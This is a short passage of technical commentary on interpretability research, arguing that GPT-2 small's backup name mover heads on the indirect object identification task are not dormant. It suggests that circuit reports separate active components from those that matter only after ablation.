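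The objection also applies to fewer heads than the word "backup" suggests. Ablating the eight documented backups in intact GPT-2 small hurts performance slightly more than ablating the name movers, so as a group the backups are not dormant even on the standard IOI prompts. A published circuit could address both sides by listing the components active on the tested prompts separately from those that become important after a specified ablation.
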